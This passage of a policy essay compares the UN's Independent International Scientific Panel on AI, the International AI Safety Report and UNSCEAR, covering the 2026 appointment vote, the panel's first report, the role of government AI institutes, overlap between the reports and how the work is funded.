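The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

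The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She did not want the UN to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated, saying that the expert's links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest.

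The American delegate's reasons suggest that the vote was about economic and strategic stakes, much as in the IPCC's disputes. It could not have been a response to the panel's findings or to press coverage of them, because the panel had not yet met.

Because members serve in a personal capacity, the vote did not keep American scientists out. The panel has two, along with two from China. If it had consisted of state delegations, like UNSCEAR, the United States could have refused to send one. But no American official has helped shape the findings, so the US government has less reason to accept them.

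Britain voted for the appointments but wanted the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. Its delegate asked them to publish these procedures, which would fill part of the gap in the resolution.

### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures through May.

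The newest evidence was therefore only about a month old on publication, whereas UNSCEAR's is often several years old. The next annual report is for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and by then the earlier figures will be a year old. The panel plans to cover fast-moving subjects in its briefs, though Oweke points out that these receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

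The members could work this quickly partly because other people had done the measuring. Their report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete, and its references include a page dated 8 May from METR, the small technical group that produced the measurements. Less than eight weeks later, the much more prominent panel was presenting evidence of this kind to every government, and the two bodies had not needed to negotiate a formal agreement first.

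It is slightly unclear how far the members agree. According to its written disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. At the launch, however, Ressa called it the minimum that they all agreed on. If she is right, the report may omit serious risks because experts could not agree on them, a weakness James Hansen saw in the IPCC's sea-level projections. If the disclaimer is more accurate, readers cannot tell which points some members doubted.

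Ressa said the panel wrote mainly for governments but also for the public. At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before their release. Both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job. Ressa thought the absence of recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

People still treated the report as a call to act. At the same event, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait. The Indian Express went further in its headline, *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, though the article mostly describes the findings. Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept closer to the panel's own press release in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

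The panel had estimated that the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The Indian Express first reported this as the American share of all AI computing capacity, then quoted the panel's exact words further down. This was much less serious than turning "no discernible increase" into "no effect", but both errors came from dropping a qualifier.

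Press attention shows that the launch reached people outside the field, but not that governments accept the findings. Better evidence of acceptance would be delegates from rival countries relying on the same passages when they negotiate in 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

Rapid assessment of AI began before the UN panel. In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England backed a British plan for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. A second edition appeared about a year later, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*.

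About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the report.

Nominating an adviser commits a government to much less than approving an IPCC summary does, so nobody can fairly cite the report as something the thirty countries agreed to. In return, the writers did not have to negotiate the wording with governments. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the interim version was excessively negative, and the report recorded this as a dissent. The footnotes that Morse and colleagues propose would let states disagree in much the same way.

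The Safety Report is close to the yearly assessment that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but they thought it needed a permanent home and wider membership. Britain alone had set the rules for the first edition, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. The report's writers also relied on published sources and could not use companies' confidential data.

### What the AI bodies took from UNSCEAR

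| | UNSCEAR | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Delegations from 31 states | 40 people in a personal capacity | Independent writers, with advisers whom governments nominate |
| Control of the text | State delegations in plenary | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and writers |
| Subject | Radiation levels and effects | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks of advanced AI |
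| Timing | Five-year programme, with separate evaluations | Annual report and shorter briefs | About once a year |
| Mandate | Standing | Assembly may reconsider it at the session that begins in 2027 | One year at first, then a further edition |
| Support | UN regular budget and a small trust fund | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Britain's AI institute hosted the first edition |
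| Profile | Low | High | High, with launches linked to AI summits |

Like UNSCEAR, the UN panel has a direct link to the General Assembly, is separate from regulation and makes no recommendations. The panel covers only non-military AI, which resembles UNSCEAR's avoidance of nuclear war, except that governments wrote the panel's limit into its founding resolution. This limit removes an obvious source of conflict, but if governments want AI weapons assessed, another body will have to do it.

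The panel has rejected UNSCEAR's low profile, slow cycle and state delegations. It has also taken on a much wider subject, and the seven parts of its first report cover topics as different as computer science, farming, democracy and child safety. If a narrow mandate helps UNSCEAR avoid disputes, the panel should expect more disputes than UNSCEAR has.

The panel's position is also less secure. The UN calls it a standing mechanism, but the resolution lets the Assembly decide whether to continue its terms of reference. The February vote suggests that a comfortable majority would keep the panel, but the review could come halfway through its members' three-year terms.

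The Safety Report follows UNSCEAR's model less closely. Like UNSCEAR, it covers a fairly narrow technical subject and relies on specialist authors, but states have even less control over its text than over the UN panel's, since the General Assembly at least appoints the panel's members.

### Government institutes as a technical layer

Both AI reports bring together existing research, so other organizations have to get access to the models, run the tests and check the results. Government AI institutes are an obvious choice for this work. By August 2024, ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up such institutes and said they would form a network. Britain's institute had already shown its value by supporting the Safety Report.

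Pouget and colleagues suggested that institutes could act as go-betweens for companies and the scientists writing a public report. A company would give an institute its test results or data on how people use its systems. The institute would remove confidential details, combine the data with other companies' and pass the results to the scientists. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report, or if it protected those that shared information honestly. Morse and colleagues wanted the British institute, acting for the whole network, to help lead the UN panel's work on capabilities and risks.

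A low profile suits technical testing more than any other part of AI assessment. Companies will not share sensitive results with people who might leak them, and testers need time to find their own mistakes before anyone repeats their numbers. In METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, private access let investigators correct a misunderstanding about their data, but OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. If scientists could get company data only through an institute, outsiders would have trouble telling what it had left out.

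Trust between countries is a harder problem. Pouget and colleagues thought the network could cope well with political disputes because it was small and technical, but they rated it weak on global inclusion. Its members were mostly rich countries on good terms with one another, and it was unclear whether China would take part. The Chinese government has little more reason to rely on a British test of an American model than the Soviet government had to rely on American studies of fallout in 1955.

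UNSCEAR solved a similar problem by having scientists from rival states examine the same evidence. AI institutes could also run the same test on the same model, each with its own staff. If Chinese and American institutes got similar results, governments elsewhere would have good reason to believe them. If the results differed, the institutes could compare their methods before either published.

### Whether the reports duplicate each other

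The UN says its panel fills a gap left by existing bodies and contrasts it with one-off reports. This is not quite fair to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out before the panel first reported. The panel and the report both cover rapid progress in capabilities, malicious use and the difficulty of controlling advanced systems, and Bengio helps lead both.

Duplication takes time that experts could spend on something else. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two assessments that both rely on METR's time horizons do not independently confirm each other, because an error in METR's method would affect both.

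The UN panel and the Safety Report serve different purposes. The panel covers health, education and the gap between rich and poor countries, which the narrower Safety Report largely leaves out. A government that cares mainly about access to AI may ignore a report devoted to risk. Because the two overlap, one could also go on reporting on advanced AI if the other lost its mandate or money.

To reduce the overlap, Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN formally request the yearly report on advanced AI and use it in its own work, so that its experts would not have to review the same literature again. A report can also influence the UN without a formal arrangement. The British government commissioned the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and it influenced UN work because people found it useful. If the panel's chapters on risk add little to the Safety Report over the next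 few editions, the complaint about duplication will be much stronger.

### When two reports disagree

Separate reports will sometimes give different answers, and a government could then quote whichever suits it. Some answers will differ only because the evidence comes from different dates. Suppose one report finds that the best AI agents can complete 10-hour tasks, and another uses evidence from six months later. If that task length doubles every four months, the later report should give about 28 hours. Both would be right, but a reader who overlooked the dates might think the experts disagreed by a factor of nearly three.

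The two estimates of Chernobyl deaths caused similar confusion. The AI assessment bodies can prevent such confusion by agreeing on definitions and stating clearly which systems and dates each number covers. A slow technical group could do this well.

Other conflicts between reports will reflect real disagreement, and these can be useful. If two competent groups estimate a risk differently, policymakers learn that the evidence does not settle it. Morse and colleagues wanted each report to include every credible position for a similar reason. Pouget and colleagues also warned that pressure to make two reports match could damage the yearly report's independence.

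The danger is greater when the two bodies disagree without saying why. Each could reduce it by publishing a short note whenever its conclusion differs from the other's, to explain whether the difference comes from newer data, a different definition or a different judgement.

### Who pays for the quiet part

UNSCEAR's staffing crisis shows the risk of leaving the technical work to a little-known group. But being well known has not given the UN panel secure funding either. In the resolution, the Secretary-General was asked to support the panel from existing resources, and donors were encouraged to help. The panel's secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and said the panel could not have done its work without them.

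The secretariat's staff list gives some idea of what a public body needs. It includes three people for communications, two for fundraising and logistics, three for editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from UN organisations. A technical group could spend less on publicity, but it would need more people to run tests.

One advantage AI institutes have over UNSCEAR is that governments have their own reasons to fund them. A country that can test AI systems does not have to take a company's word for what those systems do. But Pouget and colleagues noted that the institutes remain subject to domestic politics, and that some might have to take staff from other core tasks to help with an international report.

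Work that no single country needs for itself, such as agreeing on definitions, repeating another institute's tests or studying causes over several years, is the most likely to be underfunded. Donors to an annual public report could set aside a fixed share of their money for this work. That would be safer than a separate appeal, because governments that want the report would also be paying for the measurements behind it.
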